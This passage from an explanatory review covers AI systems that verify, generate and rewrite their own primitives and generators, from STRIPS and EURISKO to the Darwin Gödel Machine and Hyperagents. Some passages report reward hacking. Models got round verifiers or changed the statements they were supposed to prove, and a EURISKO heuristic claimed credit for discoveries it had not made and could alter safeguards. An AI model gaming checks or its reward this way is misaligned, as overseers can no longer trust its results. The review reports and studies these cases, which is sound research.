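Language models can now write many of these proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that the program met the specification. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically, while Lean usually requires the author to construct it. The tasks also differed between languages, so the rates are not directly comparable.

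These results are about a year old, and models have since worked on much longer proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 developed a proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The researchers provided a template and high-level guidance, and reviewed the results.

How a model writes a program affects how hard the program is to prove correct. *P³* (2026) gives an example of two programs that compute the same value, one of which keeps a running result. To prove that version correct, the model has to find a stronger statement relating the running result to the rest of the computation. If it can't, it has to rewrite the program and discard the proof it has started. A generator that plans both together may therefore have an easier task.

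Models sometimes find ways around the verifier instead of proving the program correct. Bursuc and colleagues observed several such strategies and added checks to catch them. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system that helps researchers prove that real-time software meets its deadlines, audits every proof its agents submit. It checks that the agent hasn't changed the statement it was supposed to prove and that the proof contains only permitted commands. The audit runs in a separate process, so nothing the agent did to its own environment can affect the result. But nobody has formally verified the audit yet.

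Even a valid proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Succinct's engineers report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that they found no shortcuts in Claude's proofs, but did find subtle errors in the definitions the proofs depended on. For example, Claude confused "for every x there is a y" with "there is one y for every x". For the file-keeping agent, this would be the difference between every file having a backup on some disk and one disk holding backups of all the files. Succinct recommends that people write these definitions themselves and use the model only for proofs.

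Another approach is to prove only that a tool stays within certain limits. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes attaching to a skill a proof that it uses only the capabilities it declares. Such a proof could show that "archive" writes only to the store, but not that it stores the right file or what the language model will do with the skill. Metere's software has unit tests and a demonstration on one sample skill, so it is too early to know how well the method works on real skill collections.

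Systems also need a policy for skills without a proof. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a person approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. A verified skill would need approval only for capabilities its description does not include. An unverified "archive" skill would therefore need approval each time it deletes an original.

### "Compress" and the old rule

A checker could apply the agent's rule about keeping one copy by counting either the files the agent has recorded as copies of the report or the files whose contents match the report's. If the records are correct at the start, the two counts always agree for programs built from the four old actions, because "copy" preserves contents and none of the other actions changes them.

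The two ways of counting can disagree once the agent adds "compress". Suppose a faulty version cuts off the second half of the report. The agent still has a file recorded as the report, so a checker that counts records would approve the program. A checker that counts matching contents would reject it, but would also reject a version that compresses the report perfectly, since the compressed file no longer matches the original. A better proof wouldn't solve this, because neither count measures whether the user can get the report back, which is what the designers wanted.

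The agent therefore needs a new specification. For every file, it must keep either an exact copy or a compressed version from which "decompress" can restore the exact contents. The proof about "compress" then has to establish that, for all data d,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

Proofs of this kind exist for real software. Leo de Moura reports in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI system converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved this property for every compression level. The theorem applies only to data smaller than one gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes), so a contract based on it would need that limit as a precondition. Later automated testing found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover: a denial-of-service flaw in a part with no specification, and a memory error in the C++ runtime that Lean programs rely on.

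The equation doesn't cover other ways to lose the report. The computer might crash while "compress" is overwriting the file, or the agent might later delete or replace "decompress", which would make the compressed files unreadable. The specification has to protect "decompress" as well as the files.

The agent can check each result instead of proving "compress" correct. It writes the compressed version to a new file, decompresses that into a third file, and deletes the original only if "compare" finds that the third file matches it. If "compress" is faulty, the agent wastes some time and disk space but keeps the report. This still relies on "decompress" and "compare" working correctly, and the old rule still has to change before the agent may delete the original.

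If the agent wrote the new rule itself, it would reach level three. A non-definable primitive can lead a system towards level three because the system may be unable to use it safely, or at all, until someone changes the rule.

### Learned skills and the limits of testing

A neural network trained at run time can also become a new primitive. Suppose the agent trains a network on the user's past deletions and adds an action called "flag", which marks files the user probably won't need. Adjusting the network's parameters is not self-programming by the editorial's definition, but adding the trained network to A as an action puts the agent at level two in the virtual machine where it plans.

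We could expand "flag" into additions and multiplications, but none of those steps would correspond to an idea like "the user won't need this file". We also can't easily write a postcondition for "flag", because no formula defines which files a user will need. Lu similarly points out that we can describe a language model exactly as a function from inputs to outputs, but that description includes the model's mistakes, so we need a separate argument that its answers are correct.

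Testing can provide such an argument when there are few possible inputs. If "flag" used only ten yes-or-no facts about a file, the agent could test all 1,024 combinations, provided someone knew the right answers. When testing can't cover every input, some errors may go undetected. In one of Lu's examples, a learner has to find a rule about numbers written in binary and tests the inputs 3, 5 and 6. The rules "the last two digits differ" and "the third digit from the right is 1" give the same answers for all three inputs but different answers for 1.

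A set of tests that distinguishes every pair of candidate programs whose outputs differ on at least one input would help, but Lu proves that no general procedure can produce such a set from the programs' code, even for only two programs. For example, one program might always output 0, while the other outputs 1 on input t if some computation has ended within t steps, and 0 otherwise. The two differ only if the computation eventually ends. A complete set of tests would then have to include an input where they differ, so running the second program on those tests would show whether the computation ever ends. This would solve the halting problem, which no general procedure can do.

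Random tests can still show that errors are probably rare. A skill that is wrong on 2% of inputs would pass 252 random tests about 0.6% of the time. In simulations with simple logical rules, Lu required a learner to pass 252 new tests before it could stop consulting its teacher. The learner could try up to eight times, and it never stopped with an error rate above 2%. With a more informal method, in which the learner stopped once its predictions no longer changed, the error rate was above 2% in 193 of 600 trials in one setting. Neither result would apply to "flag" if the user's files later differed from those in the tests.

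Designers can also limit what a learned skill can do. For example, they could allow "flag" only to suggest files to a small verified program, which would move them to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The designers could then prove that no file disappears, whatever the network outputs. They couldn't prove that the network had chosen the right files, so the user would still have to check the folder before emptying it.

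## How systems generate new primitives, and when it pays

A proof or a test can show that a new primitive is safe to add, but not that it is worth adding. Every primitive takes resources to create, and once it is in A, the system has one more action to consider at every step of every program. The generator therefore has to find primitives that later programs will use.

Most of the methods below produce definable primitives. These add no new abilities, so their value depends on whether they help the system find good programs sooner.

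### Shortcuts from solved problems

One of the oldest methods turns a successful plan into a single action, a macro-operator. Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson added it to the STRIPS planner in 1972. After solving a problem, the planner replaces the specific objects in the plan with variables, then derives the macro's preconditions and effects from those of its steps. If the file-keeping agent has copied a report to the store and deleted the original, replacing the report with a variable f gives "archive(f)" along with its action model. Every solved problem supplies a candidate, so the planner can soon have a great many macros.

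Soar, a system that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, learns by "chunking". Soar stores its knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve this and searches for an answer. It then traces back through the rules it used to find which facts the answer depended on, and creates a new rule, or chunk, with those facts as its conditions and the answer as its action. When the same facts hold again, Soar can apply the chunk without searching.

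Suppose the file-keeping agent worked this way and couldn't decide whether to copy or delete a file first. It would simulate both orders and find that deleting first loses the file. The chunk would be "if the goal is to move a file and only one copy exists, copy first". The file's name and size wouldn't affect the answer, so the chunk wouldn't include them and would apply to other files too.

In its standard form, Soar keeps every chunk without testing whether it saves time. The chunk in this example only chooses between existing actions, which fits the editorial's claim that production systems usually build programs from basic actions alone. But a chunk can also do in one step what used to take a whole subgoal, which makes it closer to a new primitive.

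### Functions found by evolution and search

Genetic programming can evolve functions along with the programs that use them. In the version John Koza published in 1994, each program has one part that defines functions and another that calls them to produce the result. When the system recombines two programs, it exchanges code only between matching parts. It doesn't score the functions separately, so a function survives if the programs containing it do well. These "automatically defined functions" belong to individual programs, and the system doesn't store them in a shared library of reusable primitives. Koza found that they reduced the effort needed to solve harder problems with a regular structure, but could increase it on simple ones.

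Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system (OOPS) that searches for programs to solve a sequence of tasks. OOPS starts with the tasks, a way to recognise a solution, and a set of instructions with initial probabilities. It gives each candidate program running time in proportion to the program's probability, and doubles the total time until a program works. It then freezes that program, so the stored code cannot change, but later programs can call it or edit a copy. Programs can also define their own functions and call them by number.

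For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of its latest successful program and the other half on fresh programs. If the earlier solution is useless, this split at most roughly doubles the search time.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. OOPS could not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. When Schmidhuber trained it first on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, it found a short recursive program for that task in about 0.3 days. Two to three days later, it had a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks. A 30-disk puzzle takes over a billion moves.

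The Hanoi program never called the earlier one. Its first three instructions raised the probabilities of the earlier program's instructions, which made the other seven much easier to find. Schmidhuber estimates that this sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000. A stored program can therefore help a system search even if it is useless as a component.

Schmidhuber chose the training task and raised some of the initial probabilities himself. He warns that a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. He also expects useful code to become harder to find as frozen programs accumulate.

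OOPS never deletes a frozen program, but some systems do delete what they have made. *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (Skaba, 2018) describes a robot controller that generates short programs from a fixed instruction set, partly at random. It stores them as "concepts", which can take the outputs of other concepts as inputs. To limit the number of running programs, it gives each run a priority, a resource limit and an expiry time. A concept disappears when it loses its last input, so deleting one can cause many further deletions. Similarly, if the file-keeping agent deleted "archive", any primitive that called "archive" would stop working.

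### Options in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reusable skill is often an "option", which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined in 1999. It has three parts:

- the set of states in which it can start
- a policy that chooses the actions while it runs
- the probability that it stops in each state.

A basic macro always runs the same steps, but an option can respond to what happens. For example, a "back up" option could keep copying a file until a good copy appears on the backup disk. The system can choose an option the way it chooses a single action.

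The definition doesn't specify how a system should find options. A common approach is to pick a subgoal, reward the system for reaching it, and let the system learn a policy by trial and error. The designers can supply the subgoals, or an algorithm can look for states that many successful routes pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. The choice of subgoal matters because an option changes which states the system explores. Amy McGovern and colleagues showed in 1997 that ready-made sequences of actions can speed up learning on one task and slow it down on another.

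### Libraries that compress earlier programs

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, builds a library of functions from code that its programs have in common. It starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, and works in cycles. In each cycle, it uses a neural network to guide its search for programs that solve the tasks. It then looks for repeated code, including code whose repetition becomes visible only after it rewrites the programs in equivalent forms. Finally, it trains the network on tasks it has solved and on new ones it makes up by running random programs from the library. New functions can use older ones, so the library can become more abstract with each cycle.

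To decide which functions to keep, DreamCoder uses a compression objective. In simplified form, it looks for the library L that minimises

size(L) + total size of the solutions when written with L

Suppose we count each action name as one symbol. Defining "archive" takes three symbols, one for its name and two for "copy" and "delete". If the agent's past programs archive files k times, this takes 2k symbols without the new action and 3 + k with it, including the definition. The totals are equal at three uses, so "archive" is worth keeping from the fourth use onwards.

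DreamCoder measures a program's size by its probability under the current library rather than by counting symbols. More probable programs count as smaller, so compressing the solutions also makes similar programs easier to find. But the objective can only use tasks the system has already solved, and a function that compresses their solutions well might be useless for later tasks.

### Tools and skills written by language models

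A language model can write a function directly, without searching through millions of candidates. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing an agent's tools, prompts or memory is typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining its model. These parts belong to the agent's harness, the code and text around a language model whose weights stay fixed.

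Voyager, an early example that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. One part of the system proposed a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and another wrote a program for it. The model revised the program after errors, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the program in a library with a description, and later retrieved programs whose descriptions matched a new task. When the researchers removed the library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages.

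Live-SWE-agent, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues released in 2025, fixes software bugs. It starts with little more than a command line and can write its own tools while it works on a problem, such as a script that edits a particular kind of file. A tool may be useful many times within one repair, even if no later task needs it.

In an agent's skill, only the scripts can be new primitives in the editorial's sense, because they give the agent something new to execute. The instructions affect how the model plans. Experiments usually measure the effect of the skill as a whole.

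*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a way to improve skills through repeated trials. An agent starts from a generic template, reads the records of a skill's failed runs, and writes one or two revised versions. It tests them, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning rejects any version that is unusable, makes no real change, or is never loaded by the agent. The agent then decides which version to build on and when to stop. The main experiments allowed at most four new versions per skill.

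### What one extra action does to the search

The file-keeping agent can form 5,460 sequences of up to six steps from its four actions. For a task that takes six steps with those actions, the table shows how many sequences the agent may have to consider once "archive" is added as a fifth action.

| Uses of "archive" | Steps needed | Sequences with five actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 19,530 |
| 1 | 5 | 3,905 |
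| 2 | 4 | 780 |
| 3 | 3 | 155 |

Adding "archive" as a primitive makes a task made of three archives about 35 times easier to search, but makes a task that can't use it about 3.6 times harder. If the agent meets only these two kinds of task, more than about 73% of them must consist of three archives for "archive" to reduce the average search.

The agent could limit its losses by dividing its time as OOPS does. If it alternates between a search with the four old actions and a search with all five, it considers at most 310 sequences for the archiving task and 10,920 for the other task. Adding "archive" is then worthwhile if just over half the tasks use it.

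The agent could also search likely programs first. If it gives "archive" a probability of 10% and each old action 22.5%, a program of three archives has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a particular six-step program without "archive" about 1 in 7,700. With five equally likely actions, these figures are 1 in 125 and 1 in 15,625. Giving "archive" a lower probability therefore makes it speed up the search less for programs that use it and slow the search less for programs that don't.

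The harm grows quickly as the library grows. If the agent adds ten primitives that a six-step task can't use, and gives them no lower priority, the number of possible sequences rises from 5,460 to about 8.1 million.

### The utility problem

Steven Minton studied this trade-off in the 1980s. In 1985 he described MORRIS, a planner that saved part of a plan as a macro only if the part was often useful or helped with a difficult subproblem. He then worked on PRODIGY, a planner that learns rules for guiding its search. It explains why a choice succeeded or failed and turns the explanation into a general rule, a method known as explanation-based learning.

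Before applying such a rule, the planner has to test whether its conditions hold. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated that a rule is effective only if its total benefits outweigh the total cost of these tests. This is the utility problem. Minton expressed it as

utility = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of testing

Suppose a rule applies in one decision out of every hundred and saves one second each time. Its average saving is 0.01 seconds per decision. If testing its conditions takes 0.02 seconds per decision, the planner would be faster without it, even though the rule is correct. PRODIGY used its training problems to estimate how much time each rule saved, how often it applied, and how long it took to test. It also tried to simplify each rule's conditions, because a rule that is quick to test can be worth keeping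 even if it seldom applies.

Soar had the same problem. Around 1990, Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed that some chunks took so long to match against the current situation that Soar ran more slowly after learning them.

PRODIGY's rules sped up planning in Minton's experiments, but explanation-based learning doesn't in some other domains. Oren Etzioni argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) that PRODIGY depends on finding nonrecursive explanations. A recursive explanation can lead to a separate rule for each size of problem. For the file-keeping agent, this would mean one rule for a folder of three files and another for a folder of four. OOPS avoided this in its Hanoi experiment by finding one recursive program that works for any number of disks.

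Etzioni's theory also predicted that STATIC, a program that analyses a domain's description in advance, could sometimes match PRODIGY's performance. In those cases, the system gains little by learning from experience, because its designers could run the analysis before switching it on.

Language-model agents have a similar problem, since they have to read about a skill before they can tell whether it applies. The usual solution is to show the agent only each skill's name and a short description, and let it open the full instructions if the skill seems relevant. This reduces how much the agent has to read to check each skill, but it may overlook a useful one if the description is poor.

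### Do systems reuse what they store?

A system can do well on a benchmark without using its library, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the library helped. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) looked for reuse in two systems whose developers had reported gains. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, or small proved results, for use in later proofs, and TroVE stores Python functions for solving word problems.

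LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were given to the model in attempts that solved a problem, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE's final libraries contained 15 learned functions. It reused two of them, in three correct solutions across 3,201 test questions.

The researchers then tested both systems without reuse. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate store for each of 12 problems, and over two trials it solved only one fewer problem than the full system. They stopped TroVE from using its library but still allowed it 15 attempts at each question. Its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% on questions about numbers. The researchers suggest that LEGO-Prover benefited from correcting its own mistakes, and TroVE from choosing the most common answer among many attempts.

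A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that writes each proof without a library. With 50 attempts per problem on a fifth of the test set, GPT-4o solved 29.3% using LEGO-Prover and 23.1% using the simpler method. But each LEGO-Prover attempt required about six times as much computation. When both methods were given the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and its difference from the simpler method was small enough to be due to chance. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the full test set, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%, compared with 35.9% for the simpler method.

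LEGO-Prover did use some of the lemmas it retrieved, either directly or as examples to adapt, but the team didn't find the same lemma helping with several problems. The choice of problems may partly explain this, since the mathematics questions in TroVE's test are diverse and standard Python libraries already cover much of what they share. The experiments also used weaker language models than those now available. The results show that researchers should count reuse and compare methods using equal compute, but not that libraries can't work.

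### Self-written and human-written skills

Whether a system writes a skill before or after seeing the task affects what an experiment can measure. *SkillGenBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. Skills need to be general if the system has to build its library before it knows the tasks, whereas a skill written for a task the system has already seen could be little more than a saved solution.

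*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills from people and models on 87 tasks in eight areas, including finance, natural science and software engineering. Fixed test programs decided whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers rejected any human-supplied skill that gave away a task's solution. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times without skills and three times with the human-supplied ones. These skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

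For three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the model wrote itself. One session studied the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written | Human-supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
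| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three models did worse with their own skills than with none, though the size of the loss is less certain. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, cites earlier SkillsBench results in which self-written skills lowered the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

Li and colleagues examined a few runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the model never opened the skills it was given, so their content couldn't have affected the result. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. These failures reflect the experimental set-up more than how well models write skills.

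Other failures did come from the skills. In one task, a skill gave the wrong unit, millimetres, for a file's measurements, and the model used it to calculate a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed this task's test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so part of the measured loss came from the test. The clearest success is also hard to count as reuse, because the skill listed that one task's faulty components and the details its test would check.

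Human-supplied skills helped less on tasks that came with more of them. They raised the success rate by 18 to 19 percentage points on tasks with up to three skills, but by only 10 points on tasks with four or more. Tasks with many skills may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect from the utility problem. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills made results worse, sometimes by steering the model away from a simpler method that would have worked.

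An agent with a large library also has to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills help less as conditions become more realistic and agents have to choose from a large collection. Still, letting Claude Opus 4.6 retrieve and adapt skills raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, from 57.7% to 65.5%.

Self-written skills do much better if the system tests and revises them. Tao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The model succeeded on 45.5% of attempts without skills and 42.9% with skills it wrote just before starting. With skills that had gone through repeated trials and reviews, it succeeded on 55.9%, close to the 56.4% it reached with human-supplied skills. This method needs an automatic test that scores each version reliably, which many real tasks lack.

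Optimising a skill also takes a lot of computation. In a version of the method that Tao and colleagues had refined further, each skill took an average of 8.7 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That much computation is unlikely to be worthwhile for a skill that the agent uses once, but it might be for one that it uses thousands of times.

In the refined version, the agent had also used the method to improve the instructions it follows when improving skills. This raised the success rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. The refined method succeeded in 30.5% of attempts on tasks that the model could solve neither alone nor with human-supplied skills. But it succeeded in only 29.2% of attempts on tasks where only the human-supplied skills had worked at least 40% of the time. The system found some techniques that the human contributors had missed, but it did not rediscover much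 of what they knew.

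## Level three: programs that change how programs are made

Tao and colleagues' agent made a level-three change to its own generator when it rewrote the instructions it follows to improve skills. It used the new instructions for every skill it revised after that.

A level-three system can edit the generator and also principles that its designers supplied, such as the order in which a planner tries actions or the check that programs must pass. The file-keeping agent could rewrite its planner to try "archive" first whenever a disk is nearly full. It could also rewrite the procedure that creates new actions, so that any new action that deletes a file first compares the file with its copy.

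A change to the generator can have a much larger effect than a change to one primitive. Suppose one in twenty of the primitives the agent proposes is useful. An edit that raises this to one in ten gives five more useful primitives per hundred proposals, and a bad edit can do as much harm. The effect also takes longer to measure. The agent can test "archive" on a few files, but to test a new generator it has to use it to propose many primitives and then test those.

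Something also has to edit the generator. A system can avoid an endless chain of editors by letting the generator edit itself. In most recent systems, the running version edits a copy of its own code, and the copy can take over in the next round. If the copy doesn't work, the system still has the original.

Lu's theorem shows that self-revision doesn't enlarge the set of tasks a system can decide, so any advantage of level three must come from finding good programs sooner or more reliably, or from saving the designers work.

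### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early attempt at level three. His previous program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to invent and evaluate mathematical concepts. Lenat found that AM made less progress as its concepts moved further from the ones he had written the heuristics for. AM could not create new heuristics, so he designed EURISKO to create them as well as concepts.

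Ren and colleagues explain that EURISKO represented each heuristic as an object that the system could modify and test, written in the programming language Lisp. For example, a heuristic for specialising concepts that were only occasionally useful could also apply to other heuristics, or to itself.

In AM, a small change to a concept's Lisp code often produced another meaningful concept, because short Lisp functions are close to mathematical ones, but small changes to a heuristic's code mostly produced nonsense. In EURISKO, Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into many named parts, such as the conditions for using it and the actions it takes, so that changing one part was more likely to produce another sensible heuristic.

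EURISKO also had to work out which heuristics were good. It gave each one a numerical "worth" and raised this number when the heuristic helped to discover something valuable. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest worth possible. Lenat found that it looked for existing valuable discoveries and added its name to their lists of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing to them.

This was hard to prevent, because heuristics that could change any of EURISKO's code could also change any safeguard in it. Lenat solved this by putting a small part of the code where the heuristics couldn't modify it. Another new heuristic was to delete every heuristic the program had created, but by luck EURISKO deleted that one among the first.

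EURISKO's best-known success was in a national tournament for a science-fiction war game, which Lenat won in 1981 and 1982 with fleets he had designed with the program. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40%. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. The wins therefore don't show how well the program could have improved its heuristics on its own.

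### Programs that rewrite programs

Ikon Flux, a system by Nivel and Thórisson, consists of short programs that each contain a pattern and instructions for producing new code. The programs all run in parallel, and each carries out its instructions whenever an object in memory matches its pattern. Programs are objects in memory too, so they can match and rewrite other programs.

If the file-keeping agent worked this way, one program could find plans that copy a file and then delete the original, and insert a comparison between the two steps. Another could change how the agent makes its plans by finding programs that insert comparisons and modifying them to ignore temporary files.

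Programs can also influence one another without rewriting any code. Every object has values that control how long it lasts, whether other programs can use it as input, and whether it can run as a program. The software that runs the system records each rewrite, along with its running time and resource use, as a new object in memory. A program could use these records to find a rewriting program that wastes time and deactivate it.

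Ikon Flux has no ready-made planner or long-term memory, so people have to build these from the existing parts or programs have to produce them. The system also needs a hand-written starting set of knowledge, goals, example behaviours and programming skills. Nivel and Thórisson argue that it should then improve by experiment, because proving that each rewrite is beneficial would require a complete formal description of the hardware and operating system.

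Device drivers and low-level audio and video processing run on separate machines, and the rewriting programs can't read or change their code. These external parts are the only ones with side effects. If Ikon Flux needs a primitive that its language can't express, a person has to add it.

A system can therefore have some level-three abilities without all the level-two ones. A file-keeping agent built like this could rewrite its planner but would need its designers to add "compress". The editorial's scale has no separate place for such a system, because it defines level three as an addition to the first two levels.

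### An improver that improves itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite the generator. It starts with a short hand-written program called an improver. The improver takes a program s and a utility function u that scores programs. It prompts the language model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score.

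Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code if there is a utility function for improvers. STOP scores an improver I by the average quality of the programs it produces over a set of tasks:

meta-utility(I) = average of u(I(u, s)) over the tasks (u, s)

In each round, STOP gives the current improver its own code and this function:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(meta-utility, Iₜ₋₁)

Suppose the task is to speed up three slow scripts, and each result is scored by its speed. If an improver produces scripts that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its meta-utility is the average, 0.6. A revised improver whose scripts score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has a meta-utility of 0.7, so it is the better choice for the next round.

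With GPT-4, the improvers got better over several rounds and also did better on tasks outside the original set. GPT-4 rewrote the improvers to use search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell. STOP doesn't change the model, so the model must already be good enough to improve the improver.

The meta-utility directly measures the ability to produce good programs, which level three is supposed to improve. But it takes a lot of computation, because STOP has to run each proposed improver on every task before scoring it.

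### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses an easier substitute, an agent's score on a coding benchmark. The system (DGM) consists of coding agents, each made of a language model with fixed weights and a harness written in Python. Fixing a bug in someone else's software and editing this harness are both programming tasks, so the researchers assumed that an agent that scores higher on the benchmark will also be better at improving itself.

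The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. The DGM tests its rewrites instead. It starts with an archive containing a single agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

The first step of each cycle is to choose a parent from the archive. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to its weight:

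weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the DGM is about twice as likely to choose the first agent. Once the first agent has ten such children, its weight falls to about 0.045, slightly below the second agent's. Weaker agents therefore get a chance to produce something useful.

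Next, the DGM gives a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and a record of a task the parent failed. o1 suggests one general improvement, written as a software bug report. The parent then treats the report as an ordinary coding task, except that it edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The child first attempts ten benchmark tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the most promising agents attempt another 140 because scores on a small set are noisy.

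Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have rejected both.

Over 80 cycles, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools. They also changed how they worked, for example by making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The editing tools are new primitives, but making and comparing several attempts is a level-three change because it affects how the agent produces every program, including its next edit to itself.

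The DGM's agents can't edit the benchmark, the formula for choosing parents, the rules for the archive, or the step in which o1 suggests an improvement.

### What self-editing added to the DGM

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with versions that each lacked one of its features. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so later agents could improve at the benchmark but never used their improvements to edit other agents. The Polyglot column shows results on a small part of Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

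| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the full DGM raised the success rate from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Self-editing helped, but a version of DGM with a fixed editor achieved most of the gain, including 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. A full DGM run on that benchmark cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 with the fixed editor. The researchers report that progress with the fixed editor slowed early, so more cycles might not have closed the gap. But they didn't compare the two versions at equal cost.

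OpenHands, an existing agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DGM had started from a much simpler agent and matched a good human design without copying it.

The final agent's improvements didn't always carry over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of its tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the DGM developed its agent with o3-mini, and with either of two Claude models, that agent solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent did.

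The experiment also gives some evidence against Thórisson and colleagues' claim that more levels make a system less stable. In the full DGM, which could improve its editor, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Still, almost half of the DGM's new agents had lost this basic ability. Without the archive, one bad edit could hold back everything that followed, and that version made almost no progress.

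### Making the meta agent editable

The DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code. This holds for coding but not for most other tasks. For example, getting better at judging research papers doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing its code. The step that suggests improvements also mentions coding tasks specifically, and the agents can't change it.

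In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined two parts into a single program, which they called a "hyperagent". The task agent does the task, and the meta agent can edit any part of the program, including itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) contrasts Voyager, a Minecraft agent that doesn't rewrite the machinery that improves it, with Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent, which make that machinery editable.

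The cycle is similar to the DGM's. The system chooses a parent with almost the same formula, but replaces the midpoint of 0.5 with the average score of the three best agents. As these agents improve, the others need higher scores to keep the same weight.

The parent's meta agent then receives the location of its code, the results of earlier agents and the number of cycles left. At the start of a run, its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. By generation 66, the hyperagents in this run had created a memory of notes for later generations. According to these notes, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of all papers. Generation 66 accepted 94% and judged only 52% correctly. The meta agent blamed phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair" and proposed replacing them with explicit reasons for rejecting a paper.

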